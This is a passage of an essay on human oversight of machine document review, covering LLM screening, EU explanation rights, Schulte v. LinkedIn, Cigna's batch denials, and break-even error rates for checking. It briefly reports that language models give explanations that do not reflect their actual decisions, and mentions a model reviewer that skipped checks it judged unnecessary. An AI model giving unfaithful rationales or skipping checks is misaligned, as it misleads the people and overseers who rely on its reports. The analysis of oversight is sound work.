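Suppose the pipeline gives the model passages A and B, and the model returns "yes" with a confidence of 90 on the grounds that the study covers a simulated population that matches the census. The paper clearly meets the other three criteria, so the pipeline includes it. Anyone can confirm in seconds that the stated reason is true. But for this criterion, the pipeline never gave the model passage D, the best argument for exclusion. The design makes this a general risk, because subtracting similarity to the exclusion rule gives low scores to passages that count against a paper.

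Two experts then read the paper. The first includes it for the same reason the software did. The second excludes it because the insurer's members don't represent the population. The criterion supports both decisions because it doesn't specify which group must be representative, the simulated people or the people whose data produced the equation.

When a colleague asks the first expert why she ignored the insurer, she says she thought the problem was minor, but in fact she never opened the supplement that contains passage D. She may sincerely believe her answer, and no one can easily disprove it. The objection is right about this. The team can even test the software more thoroughly than an expert, who can't forget a passage once she has read it. They can rewrite passage D to describe a far less representative group and run the pipeline again. If the decision never changes, the passage probably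 plays no part in it.

The colleague then asks her about two variations. She would exclude the paper if all the simulated adults had been the insurer's members. She would also exclude it if the equation came only from men but the simulation included women, unless someone had shown that the equation also worked for women. Her answers reveal a better rule, which is that the simulated population must be representative and the equation must have been tested on the kinds of people it is applied to. She looks up the published equation and finds that researchers had tested it successfully on a national sample, so she keeps the paper for a reason that neither she nor the software gave at first.

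Her colleagues can now criticise this rule, write it into the criteria and apply it to earlier papers, whether or not she had it in mind when she made her first decision. Software could do much of that rechecking. A strong language model might well propose the same rule if given all four passages and asked whether the criterion settled the case. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar's pipeline had no such step, because its model judged one passage at a time against fixed criteria. The expert's firmer advantage is that she may know the review's purpose and have the authority to change its criteria. She loses that advantage if nobody questions her, or if she has to work too fast to notice passage D.

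### What European law requires

People in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed contradicted the refusal, because it suggested that her credit was very good.

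The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used, so that she can give her side and contest the result. Providing an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The company must explain the system even if it is complex, and must also explain any difference between the actual assessment and the one it disclosed.

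Companies can't refuse all explanation by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Most litigation review and literature screening probably falls outside it, because rejecting an email or a study rarely decides anything about an individual. It is more likely to matter for applications for credit or a job. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. This particular right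 doesn't apply if an analyst really makes the decision, so a rejected applicant could be entitled to less explanation when a person decides than when the decision is automated.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for any organisation that plans to send applicants whatever reason the model wrote, because a plausible reason that had no effect on the decision would not describe the principles actually applied. For credit profiling, the Court suggested the more practical approach of telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

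To find out what would have changed a decision, an organisation should rerun the system on altered data, because the model's own explanation is unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make simple predictions and then generate changes to the input that would reverse them. When the task was to predict someone's income from age and education, these changes worked 97% of the time on average, but were often much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models' answers worked only 36% of the time. An applicant who made the change a model suggested could therefore still be rejected.

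Mayne and colleagues could run every possible input because their largest data set had only 1,936 combinations. Nobody can do that with a letter or a CV, but an organisation can vary the facts named in its criteria, along with details that should make no difference, such as the applicant's name. It should also run the unchanged document several times to see how much the answer varies by chance. If the supplier may later withdraw the model, the organisation needs to run these tests before then and keep the results with the decision.

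## Who answers for a wrong decision

An organisation may know why its software rejected a document and still have nobody responsible for correcting the mistake. Many people would keep an expert in document review for that reason alone, because a machine can't answer for a decision and so a person must. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle which person should answer or what they must be able to do. A lawyer who designs a sampling plan and a doctor who clicks through a batch of denials both put their names to the result, but the doctor may have no real chance of preventing the next error.

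### Accountability, liability and signatures

A person or body is accountable for a decision if they must explain it, can change the outcome, and face consequences when it is wrong. Outsiders also need to know who is accountable so they can ask for an explanation.

Legal liability, a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, can fall on an organisation in which nobody understands the error, or on someone who had no part in the review. General Motors' fund compensated families for deaths linked to the faulty ignition switch, but those payments did not make anyone answer for the 2003 complaint that NHTSA's contractors had categorised under headlight switches.

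A signature shows only who accepted a role. The signer may have had no time to read the document or no authority to reject the machine's answer. If the signer's disagreement would have changed nothing, the signature does little more than identify someone to blame.

Having a person read the documents doesn't guarantee accountability either. NHTSA's initial screener saw every complaint and could have forwarded any of them, but he worked without written criteria and with minimal supervision, so hardly anyone could question his decisions.

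### Schulte v. LinkedIn

The best-known legal test of machine decisions that no person reviewed is *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn Premium subscribers sued the company in January 2022, alleging that it had monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. A court order on electronic documents required each side to disclose whether it planned to use technology-assisted review to filter out non-responsive documents.

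On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and disclosed that it would use Relativity aiR, the product in Keeling's and Redgrave's tests, on the documents that matched them. After the plaintiffs asked for more information eight days later, LinkedIn disclosed that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final responsiveness decisions, and that people were checking samples from each category of those decisions (a sample audit). aiR had 204,444 documents to judge. Lawyers would need about 2,900 to 5,100 hours to read them at the pace McQuillen and McCann give.

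The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering with search strings and to make it run aiR on all the files of the 19 people whose documents it was searching. They also asked for the tool's estimated elusion, its error rate and the number of people checking its decisions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused every request in an order signed on 30 June and entered the next day.

The plaintiffs argued that filtering with search strings would remove responsive documents before the tool could assess them. Beeler answered that they had not shown any of the 25 strings to be deficient, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). If they had shown that the strings were too narrow, their concern "might be warranted". Running aiR on everything would also have been a heavy burden, since two people's files alone came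 to about 800 gigabytes. She ordered the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs return to court if they couldn't agree.

She gave two reasons for refusing the error figures. First, LinkedIn had already met the order on electronic documents, which required it to disclose only that it was using the technology. Second, the plaintiffs were seeking what US lawyers call "discovery on discovery", meaning evidence about how an opponent searched for documents. Courts disfavour such requests unless the requesting party can identify a specific deficiency in what it received, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection.

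The order does not decide whether a language model may make final responsiveness decisions, because the plaintiffs never objected to that. Peck calls it the first federal decision to accept the practice, but he also notes that the plaintiffs did not challenge the practice and the court did not question it. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that the issue "was not the subject of a ruling". Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) also note in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that the court did not expressly approve the use of AI. The judge's silence is weak evidence of acceptance, since she might have said so if she had found the practice plainly improper. The order binds no other court, and it doesn't describe how LinkedIn would check for privileged documents.

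### Who can see the error rate

ComplexDiscovery notes that, under the order, the plaintiffs must find a specific gap before they can see the elusion measurement, which only the party holding the discarded documents can make.

LinkedIn's statement that people checked samples from each category could describe a very good audit or a very poor one. Suppose that aiR rejected 180,000 of the 204,444 documents. By the rule of three, if a random sample of 1,500 rejections contained no misses, there could still be up to 360 among the 180,000. If a sample of only 100 contained no misses, there could be up to about 5,400. Even a perfect elusion figure would cover only the documents that matched a search string, not those that the strings removed.

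There is a good argument for the court's position. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) points out that the rule against discovery on discovery applies whatever method a party uses. If LinkedIn had hired contract lawyers, the plaintiffs would have faced the same obstacle in asking how often those lawyers were wrong, and Redgrave's comparison suggests that the error rate could have been embarrassingly high. Demanding error rates only from parties that use software would reward those that never measure their human reviewers. Litigation would also take longer and cost more if every search led to a dispute about the search itself.

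The comparison with human reviewers is less reassuring when one badly worded instruction affects every document. Lawyers on a team of 24 will make different mistakes, and when one misses a document, another will sometimes find a near-copy. A prompt that defines an issue too narrowly can keep every document on that issue out of the production. The requesting party can look for such a gap by comparing the production with documents from other sources or by checking email threads for missing messages, but this works only if the missing document has left a trace elsewhere.

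Two days after Beeler signed her order, a court in the same district was more demanding. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, which Berman and colleagues describe, Uber had trained a classifier on documents that its reviewers had labelled. After the Commission objected to the scope of the production, the court ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents tagged as non-responsive, so the Commission could check whether the reviewers had understood relevance correctly. A prompted model has no such training set, so the nearest equivalent would be a sample of the documents it rejected, or the prompt itself.

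It is still unsettled whether an opponent can obtain the prompt. Berman and colleagues compare prompts to the written instructions that lawyers give human reviewers, which courts generally protect as the lawyers' work product. They also list aiR's outputs for each document, including a score, a rationale and considerations that could reverse the prediction. These outputs might help an opponent find a systematic error, but no court has settled whether a party must disclose them.

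Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on disclosure beforehand. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a case from the same district in which the two sides agreed to share their prompts, validation results and elusion rates. They also agreed on how to handle search terms combined with AI review, including letting the requesting party sample the documents that would be excluded. A plaintiff who expects the other side to use a language model would do well to ask for similar terms at the outset, though a party with little bargaining power may not get them.

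### What the lawyer certifies

In a US federal case, a lawyer usually answers for a document production. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer for the responding party to sign each response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the response is consistent with the rules. If the certification breaches the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the lawyer, the client or both.

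Rule 26(g) has never required a lawyer to read every document. ComplexDiscovery argues that when most documents go unread, the "reasonable inquiry" consists of the choices behind the prompt, the sampling and the records of validation, and that a lawyer who can't explain those choices will struggle to defend the signature. The rule therefore fits a sample audit fairly well. The lawyer can give reasons for the process, can change it before the production goes out, and can be penalized for carelessness.

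In the running example, a clean sample of 1,500 rejections supports a claim of only about 83% recall. Rule 26(g) sets no minimum recall, so whether 83% is enough depends on the case and the cost of reviewing more documents. A lawyer who signed without working out this figure would be vouching for a process without knowing its quality.

The signing lawyer has a strong duty, but it is hard to enforce because few people outside her own side can check whether she has met it. A court can punish a careless certification only after somebody discovers the carelessness, and under the approach in *Schulte* the opponent may never see the validation results.

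Some litigators have defended a larger role for human judgement. LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026), which the law firm Winston & Strawn also posted as its authors' personal opinion, predicted that human judgement would remain central to deciding what a party hands over. No court had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI for those decisions, so the article expected companies with a great deal at stake to wait for rulings on error rates, validation and human oversight. It was much more positive about using AI to analyse documents received from the other side, because nobody has to certify that work to a court.

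The article recommends human review mainly because lawyers know how to defend it, and does not claim that human reviewers find more of the relevant documents. Contract lawyers may miss many relevant documents, but a judge is unlikely to be surprised that a party used them. This argument gets weaker each time a court readily accepts automated review.

*Schulte* only slightly narrows the gap in authority described in the January article. In a follow-up, *The Scaffolding*, Malhotra and Lombardo treat the order as confirming the earlier forecast that courts would "begin to articulate the rules of the road". That reading is reasonable, since Beeler dealt with disclosure and filtering, two of the expected topics. But LinkedIn had gone ahead with the practice that the January article expected most companies to avoid for the year, though one company's choice is little evidence of what the rest will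 do. No ruling in the case declares the practice reasonable.

English judges have so far been more receptive to AI that assists people than to AI that replaces them. ComplexDiscovery, citing the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to either require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms*. The tribunal said the technology was neither experimental nor generally inappropriate where it supplements human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle a case that large and complicated.

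### The rule for systematic reviews

Medical and environmental researchers have adopted a more explicit rule. In a joint position statement for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, Flemyng et al. (2025) allow review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Review authors must use it with human oversight, and they remain accountable for the content, methods and findings, and for the decision to use AI.

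The statement bases human oversight on an earlier choice, when authors weigh the time AI would save against the harm its errors could do. It doesn't define oversight as a person confirming every decision. Authors should consider who will use the review, how much error those readers can tolerate, and how to limit the damage. They may have to pilot the tool on their own material if existing evaluations don't cover a similar subject. A well-designed sample audit could meet these requirements, although Cochrane's separate rules still call for two people to judge which studies are eligible.

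In rapid reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second reviewer. The software would then catch what the person misses, which reverses the usual arrangement of a person overseeing the software.

The largest difference from *Schulte* is what outsiders learn.

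| | *Schulte v. LinkedIn* | Joint statement on evidence reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the result | The lawyer who signs, and the client | The authors of the review |
| Human role | People check samples of the tool's decisions | Human oversight, in no fixed form |
| What others learn about the tool | Its name, its role and the kind of checking | Also its version, how the authors validated it, and its limitations |
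| What others learn about its errors | Nothing, unless they first show a specific deficiency | The evidence that the authors relied on to justify the tool |

Review authors must report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible. They must also disclose any financial or other interest they have in the tool. Where practical, they should publish the prompts, outputs and code. A reader who suspects that the software excluded an important study can then check without first proving that the study is missing.

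This openness is easier in research than in litigation. Most of the documents in a research review are published papers that anyone can look up, and the authors usually want the same answer as their readers. In litigation, a company's emails may contain trade secrets, and its opponent is looking for grounds to attack it. These differences explain why a court would protect the documents, but they are a weaker reason to protect a single number, such as the elusion rate.

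The statement sets out no penalties, so enforcement depends on journal editors, who can ask for missing evidence or reject a review. It also relies on tool developers to publish honest evaluations. Flemyng and colleagues complain that commercial developers are often opaque about their tools' limitations, and an author can hardly be held responsible for weaknesses that a developer has concealed.

### European rules on human oversight

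European law comes closest to requiring a human in the loop, but only for certain kinds of decision, which exclude most document review. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to the kind of automated decision that triggers the right to an explanation. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

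The right to human intervention uses expert time sensibly. If a company receives 10,000 applications and rejected applicants dispute 200 of the results, a person can spend half an hour on each disputed case for 100 hours of work. Spreading the same 100 hours over every application would allow 36 seconds each. But this arrangement depends on people knowing that a decision went against them. A job applicant gets a rejection letter, while a litigant who never received an email, or a doctor who never heard of an excluded trial, doesn't know there is a decision to contest.

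Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023 with *SCHUFA*, the credit-score ruling mentioned earlier. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court rejected this argument for cases where the bank draws strongly on the score. Otherwise the woman could have had no one to explain the result, since the bank may not have known how SCHUFA calculated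 the score and SCHUFA denied making the decision.

The same reasoning could apply to other kinds of sorting. If recruiters almost never read the applications that a program ranks lowest, a court might treat the ranking as the decision, even if the company's procedures require human review. The Court's test is how much weight people give the machine's output in practice, which is a better guide to responsibility than who signed the letter.

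Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the Act specifically mentions their tendency to over-rely on the output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties don't yet apply. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

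Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the ability to intervene and doesn't require a person to confirm each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, where in most cases at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Document review by litigants and literature screening are generally not high-risk uses under the Act, but software that filters job applications is. An employer using such software will therefore have to give someone the power to overrule it, but the Act doesn't set how many rejections that person must read.

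### Review in name only

A rule that requires human review can fail even when a qualified human signs every decision. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, documents an extreme example at one of the largest US health insurers. Former employees said that an algorithm flagged tests and procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without seeing any patient records.

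The reporters found in internal documents that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken about 20 hours at the average pace. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor from the investigation, who said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

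Rucker and colleagues explain that insurance laws and regulations require company doctors to review claims before an insurer rejects them for medical reasons. A former official who helped design Cigna's system told ProPublica that his team had thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers had approved it. Insurance executives said that similar systems had existed throughout the industry.

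Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. That may well be true, and quick approval is good for patients. The reporters' account could also be true, because a system can approve the matching claims at once and send the others to doctors who deny them unread. The evidence against Cigna comes from internal records and former employees, some of them anonymous, and the records of time spent are the strongest part of it.

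The software was a simple matching program that Cigna had adopted more than a decade before the investigation. The doctors' review was nominal whether or not they trusted the program, because they could not have weighed a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. Experiments on automation bias study people who have time to disagree and often fail to, whereas the workflow the reporters described at Cigna gave doctors little chance to disagree.

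Most of the denials may have been correct. If a policy plainly doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor who read the file might reach the same answer. But a patient's file can contain a reason to cover the test that the diagnosis code doesn't show, and the law required a doctor's review because such reasons exist. Patients could appeal, but former employees said Cigna knew that many would pay the bill instead. A wrong denial that nobody appealed saved the company money and gave the doctor no sign of a mistake.

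An organisation can't identify nominal review from how often reviewers agree with the machine alone. In the running example, an analyst who checked all 94,100 rejections and caught all 50 misses would agree with the machine 99.95% of the time, while one who read nothing and confirmed every rejection would agree 100% of the time. A manager could easily miss the difference. Time per document and a record of whether the reviewer opened the file are more informative, but an analyst can open a file without reading it, so planted errors are still the better test.

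### Absorbing the blame

A powerless reviewer can end up as what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator takes the blame and the system and the organisation behind it are protected.

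One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when the speed readings were unreliable. She argues that control over such systems has shifted to machines, while people still think of the human operator as responsible.

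Suppose a safety agency has one analyst confirm a machine's rejection of 5,000 reports a day, which leaves less than six seconds for each report in an eight-hour day. One rejected report describes a fault that later kills someone, and the record shows that the analyst confirmed the rejection. Investigators can now blame the analyst, but the mistake that mattered was the decision to give one person 5,000 reports a day. If the agency disciplines the analyst and hires another without reducing the workload, the new analyst is just as likely to miss the next report of a fatal fault.

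In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets officials avoid asking whether they should use it at all.

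Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. In document review, the evidence would include the share of the machine's errors that reviewers catch and the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change. A team with neither figure could still use human reviewers, but it couldn't present them as a safeguard.

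Requiring a human still has two advantages. First, a named professional, unlike software, has a licence to lose and can refuse to sign. A doctor who won't sign 60,000 denials a month forces the company to find another doctor or slow down. This helps only if refusing is realistic, and an employee who expects to lose her job over it may well sign. Second, requiring human review gives outsiders a standard to judge the company against. The 1.2-second figure was damaging because the law called for a medical review. If the law had allowed automatic denials, the same records would have shown a company following its own procedure.

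These arguments support a human-review requirement that someone enforces by checking reviewers' workloads and the share of errors they catch. Without enforcement, a reviewer who can't realistically intervene mostly serves to take the blame.

It is fairer to hold people responsible for the decisions they control. In a machine review, they often make those decisions before anyone opens a document.

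| Decision | Who can change it | What they should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as relevant | The expert who writes the criteria or prompt | The wording, each revision and the reason for it |
| How much the machine may decide unread | The manager or lawyer who approves the process | The estimated misses, and why that number is acceptable |
| How many documents each analyst gets | The manager who sets the workload | Reading times and results on planted errors |
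| What happens to a single document | The analyst, if there was time to read it | The reason for the decision |

An analyst who ignores an obvious hazard in a report should answer for it if she had ten minutes to read the report, but if she had only six seconds, the manager who set the pace should. Dividing responsibility like this lets each person blame another. For example, the manager can claim to have relied on the expert's prompt, and the expert on the supplier's tests. One person or board therefore needs to answer for the whole process and have the power to stop it. In litigation, the lawyer who signs under Rule 26(g) already comes close to that role.

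Whoever takes the role should also answer to someone outside the organisation. A company may benefit when its software misses a damaging email, and an insurer saves money on a wrong denial that nobody appeals, so the people best placed to find these errors have a reason not to look. An outside expert could draw and read a sample of the rejected documents and report to the court or regulator only how many were wrongly rejected. The opponent would then learn how well the review had worked without seeing any irrelevant emails.

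## When the analyst can be removed

An outside expert can report how many documents the software wrongly rejected, but someone still has to decide whether that number is low enough for analysts to stop reading. That decision depends on how long it takes to find an error and how much harm a missed one does. A formula combines the two into an error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. Software with an error rate below that threshold may still need analysts, because the formula doesn't account for whether the documents will change or whether a mistake could be undone.

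### The break-even error rate

Lijo derives the formula in the preprint that describes a model reviewer skipping checks when it judged the drafts reliable. The formula comes from search theory, which the mathematician B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

Suppose a share q of the machine's decisions are wrong, and an analyst spends V minutes checking one of them. If it is wrong, the analyst needs κ minutes on average to find the error, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ at five minutes, that chance is 63% after five minutes and 86% after ten. Correcting an error takes R minutes. A missed error costs c minutes of work later, often someone else's. The expected cost of the decision, in minutes, is

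V + q × R × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) + q × c × e^(−V/κ)

Each minute of checking costs one minute. At the start, a minute has a chance of about q/κ of finding an error, and finding one saves c − R minutes. Later minutes find less, because by then the analyst has probably found any error there was. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the first moments of it are, which requires

q > κ/(c − R)

The table shows two cases, both with κ = 5 and R = 10. The rule of three gives the number of clean audits. Each audit takes 15 minutes because an auditor needs that long to find 95% of errors when finding one takes five minutes on average.

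| | A miss costs 10 hours | A miss costs 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| c, in minutes | 600 | 60,000 |
| Break-even error rate | 5/590, or 0.85% | 5/59,990, or 0.0083% |
| Clean audits needed to show that the machine is below it | 352 | about 35,900 |
| Time for those audits | 88 hours | about 9,000 hours |
| Recall at the break-even rate, in the running example | about 20% | about 99% |

In the running example, one in 1,882 of the documents the machine rejects is relevant, an error rate of 0.053%. At five minutes per document, analysts would spend an average of about 157 hours checking rejections to find one miss. They could stop checking if a miss were as bad as losing ten hours of work, but not if it were as bad as losing 1,000. The 157-hour threshold is higher than the 27 to 47 hours calculated earlier for the same discard pile because that calculation used a reviewer's normal pace of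 about a minute per document.

Recall is only 20% because the prevalence is low. If one document in 100 is relevant and missing it is as bad as losing ten hours of work, even reading unsorted documents is barely worth an expert's time. A litigant can't use this reasoning to justify handing over only a fifth of the relevant documents, because the law requires a reasonable search regardless of what the search is worth to the party making it.

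When checking is worthwhile, the best time to spend on each decision is κ × ln(q/q*), where q is the machine's error rate and q* is the break-even rate. If each miss means a loss of 1,000 hours, analysts should spend about nine minutes on each of the 94,100 rejections, or 14,500 hours in all, and about eight of the 50 misses would still get through. Better software would shorten the work, but analysts who follow the formula check less as the machine improves. The number of remaining misses would therefore stay at about eight until the machine's error rate fell below the break-even rate.

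### Where the formula fails

The model assumes that each item has at most one error that matters, corrections are always right, and checkers never change a correct decision to a wrong one. It also assumes that error detection follows the exponential pattern above. When Lijo simulated other patterns, the rule for how long to check no longer held. Anyone can verify the break-even formula in a few lines, so it matters little that Lijo works on AI software and prepared the preprint with an AI model's help.

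It matters more whether the checkers know how good the machine is. If they think it is wrong a tenth as often as it really is, and its true error rate is well above the break-even rate, they save about 12 minutes of working time per item, but the extra misses turn that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Checkers who think the machine is wrong ten times as often as it is lose only about seven minutes. An organisation that is unsure of the error rate should therefore assume the machine is worse than it looks.

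Poor checking makes the case for removing analysts look stronger than it is. The breast-screening readers described earlier had a median sensitivity of 39% for cancers the AI had missed. If analysts can find only 39% of the machine's errors however long they look, checking is worth less, and the break-even rate for a ten-hour miss rises from 0.85% to about 2.2%. A manager who wanted to remove analysts could easily exploit this by giving them too little time or showing them the machine's answer first. The comparison should therefore use the best check the organisation could realistically run.

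People often disagree about c, the harm done by an error. A missed hazard report may lead to a driver's death without affecting the agency at all. Lijo's solution is to report the value of c at which the decision changes and let others judge whether the real harm is greater. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an error does less harm than the loss of 600 minutes of work. People who can't agree on how much harm a missed document does may still agree that it does more than that.

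This doesn't help much when the harm is a death. If a miss is valued at a million hours, the break-even rate is one in 12 million, and showing that a machine meets it would take about 36 million clean audits. An agency that receives 10,000 reports a month would need 300 years to collect that many. Under the formula, such an agency could never remove its analysts, but the formula doesn't solve the problem of finding enough analysts to read every report for that long.

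### What else has to be true

The software's error rate has to be measured on the same kind of document it will review. In 2023, the US State Department began using software to decide whether old diplomatic cables are safe to declassify. It chose cables because they have a uniform structure and people had already reviewed years of them, according to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). It treated other files as a separate pilot with a separate model. Each type of document also has to be certified separately. If a miss wastes ten hours, each type needs about 352 clean audits, so a collection with ten types needs about 3,520. Analysts should keep reviewing any type that has too few documents for 352 audits.

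Removing the analyst also requires that the documents and the criteria for judging them stay stable enough for an old audit to apply. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the cable reviews, explains in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that the software had been trained on reviews of cables from 1995 and 1996, but the 1998 cables raised new topics and the department's concerns had changed by 2023. His staff therefore read a new sample of the 1998 cables, and data scientists from another part of the department retrained the software on the results before using it on the full set. Analysts should stay if the criteria change faster than experts can relabel documents.

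The named person responsible for the process needs the power to bring the analysts back, or an audit that finds a problem may change nothing. The organisation also needs experts who can label the audit samples and take over if the software fails. Both tasks become harder the longer the experts have been away from reviewing documents.

Finally, someone has to be able to notice a wrong decision and reverse it. An error that someone can easily undo has a low c.

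### Taking back a privileged letter

American law has unusually detailed rules for reversing one kind of review error, the accidental release of a privileged document. Courts used to disagree about when such a release waived the privilege, and a few held that it always did. Congress settled the conflict in 2008 by enacting Rule 502 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (United States Code, 2023). A party now keeps the privilege after a mistaken disclosure in a federal case if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. A mistaken disclosure also doesn't waive the privilege for other documents on the same subject.

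Machine review can meet the first requirement. According to the rule's explanatory note, a party that uses "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" may have taken reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. Human review still helps. In *CP Salmon v. Pritzker* (2017), which eDiscovery Law summarises, a court let the government keep its privilege partly because the documents had gone through several levels of review under time pressure.

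The party then has to act quickly. In *Mycone Dental v. Creative Nail Design* (2013), also summarised by eDiscovery Law, a third party learned during a deposition that at least one letter between it and its patent lawyer was no longer confidential. It waited 49 days to ask for the letters back, and the court refused. Under the rule, a party doesn't have to check for mistakes after handing documents over, but it must follow up on obvious signs of one.

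Lawyers can get stronger protection beforehand under Rule 502(d), which lets a federal court order that disclosures connected with a case don't waive privilege in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. Under the explanatory note, such an order can apply "irrespective of the care taken" by the disclosing party, so the two sides can skip privilege review and return privileged documents when they find them. Because a mistaken release then does much less harm, a lawyer can reasonably let software release documents at an error rate that would otherwise be reckless.

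The protection is still partial. A court can order the return of a letter and stop the opponent from using it as evidence, but it can't make the opponent's lawyers forget the strategy they read in it. The rule also covers only lawyer-client communications and material prepared for litigation, so it doesn't protect a trade secret or a medical record in the same batch. For a document that would do serious damage once an opponent read it, c remains high whatever the court orders.

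The third party in *Mycone* had a chance to act in time because a letter turned up at the deposition. When a hazard report is wrongly rejected, no similar event reveals the mistake. In theory, the agency can reverse the rejection before the accident described in the report happens again, but only if it has kept the report and can find it. An agency that lets software reject reports should therefore keep every rejected one, search the old rejections whenever a new fault comes to light, and let the people who sent reports ask for a second look.

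The State Department's software errs on the side of withholding cables. The department can release a wrongly withheld cable later, but it can't take back a secret that has been published. In a test on cables from 1997, 99.29% of the software's decisions to declassify were correct, compared with 81.43% of its decisions to keep a cable secret. People then confirm every decision to withhold.

### When nobody would read the documents anyway

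These conditions assume that experts would otherwise read the documents. Some organisations have far more documents than their experts can read, so insisting on expert review may leave most of them unreviewed.

Charlston's programme reviewed just over 100,000 cables in 2023 and expected to need to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030. His department's reviewers could handle about one terabyte of records a year. Reviewing all 250 terabytes in the Obama presidential library would take them more than two centuries. Under a presidential order, the government automatically declassifies permanent historical records after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to keep them secret, so a cable that nobody reads in time can become public by default. State Department slides published by the National Academies (2024) describe the failure to finish a year's cables as a national security risk.

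Software doesn't have to meet the break-even rate to be an improvement here. Suppose analysts have time for only 5,900 of the 100,000 documents in the running example, and recognise 85% of the relevant documents they read. If they chose at random, they would read about 59 relevant documents and recognise about 50. If they read the 5,900 that the machine marks relevant, they would recognise about 808. A much less accurate machine would still do far better than random selection.

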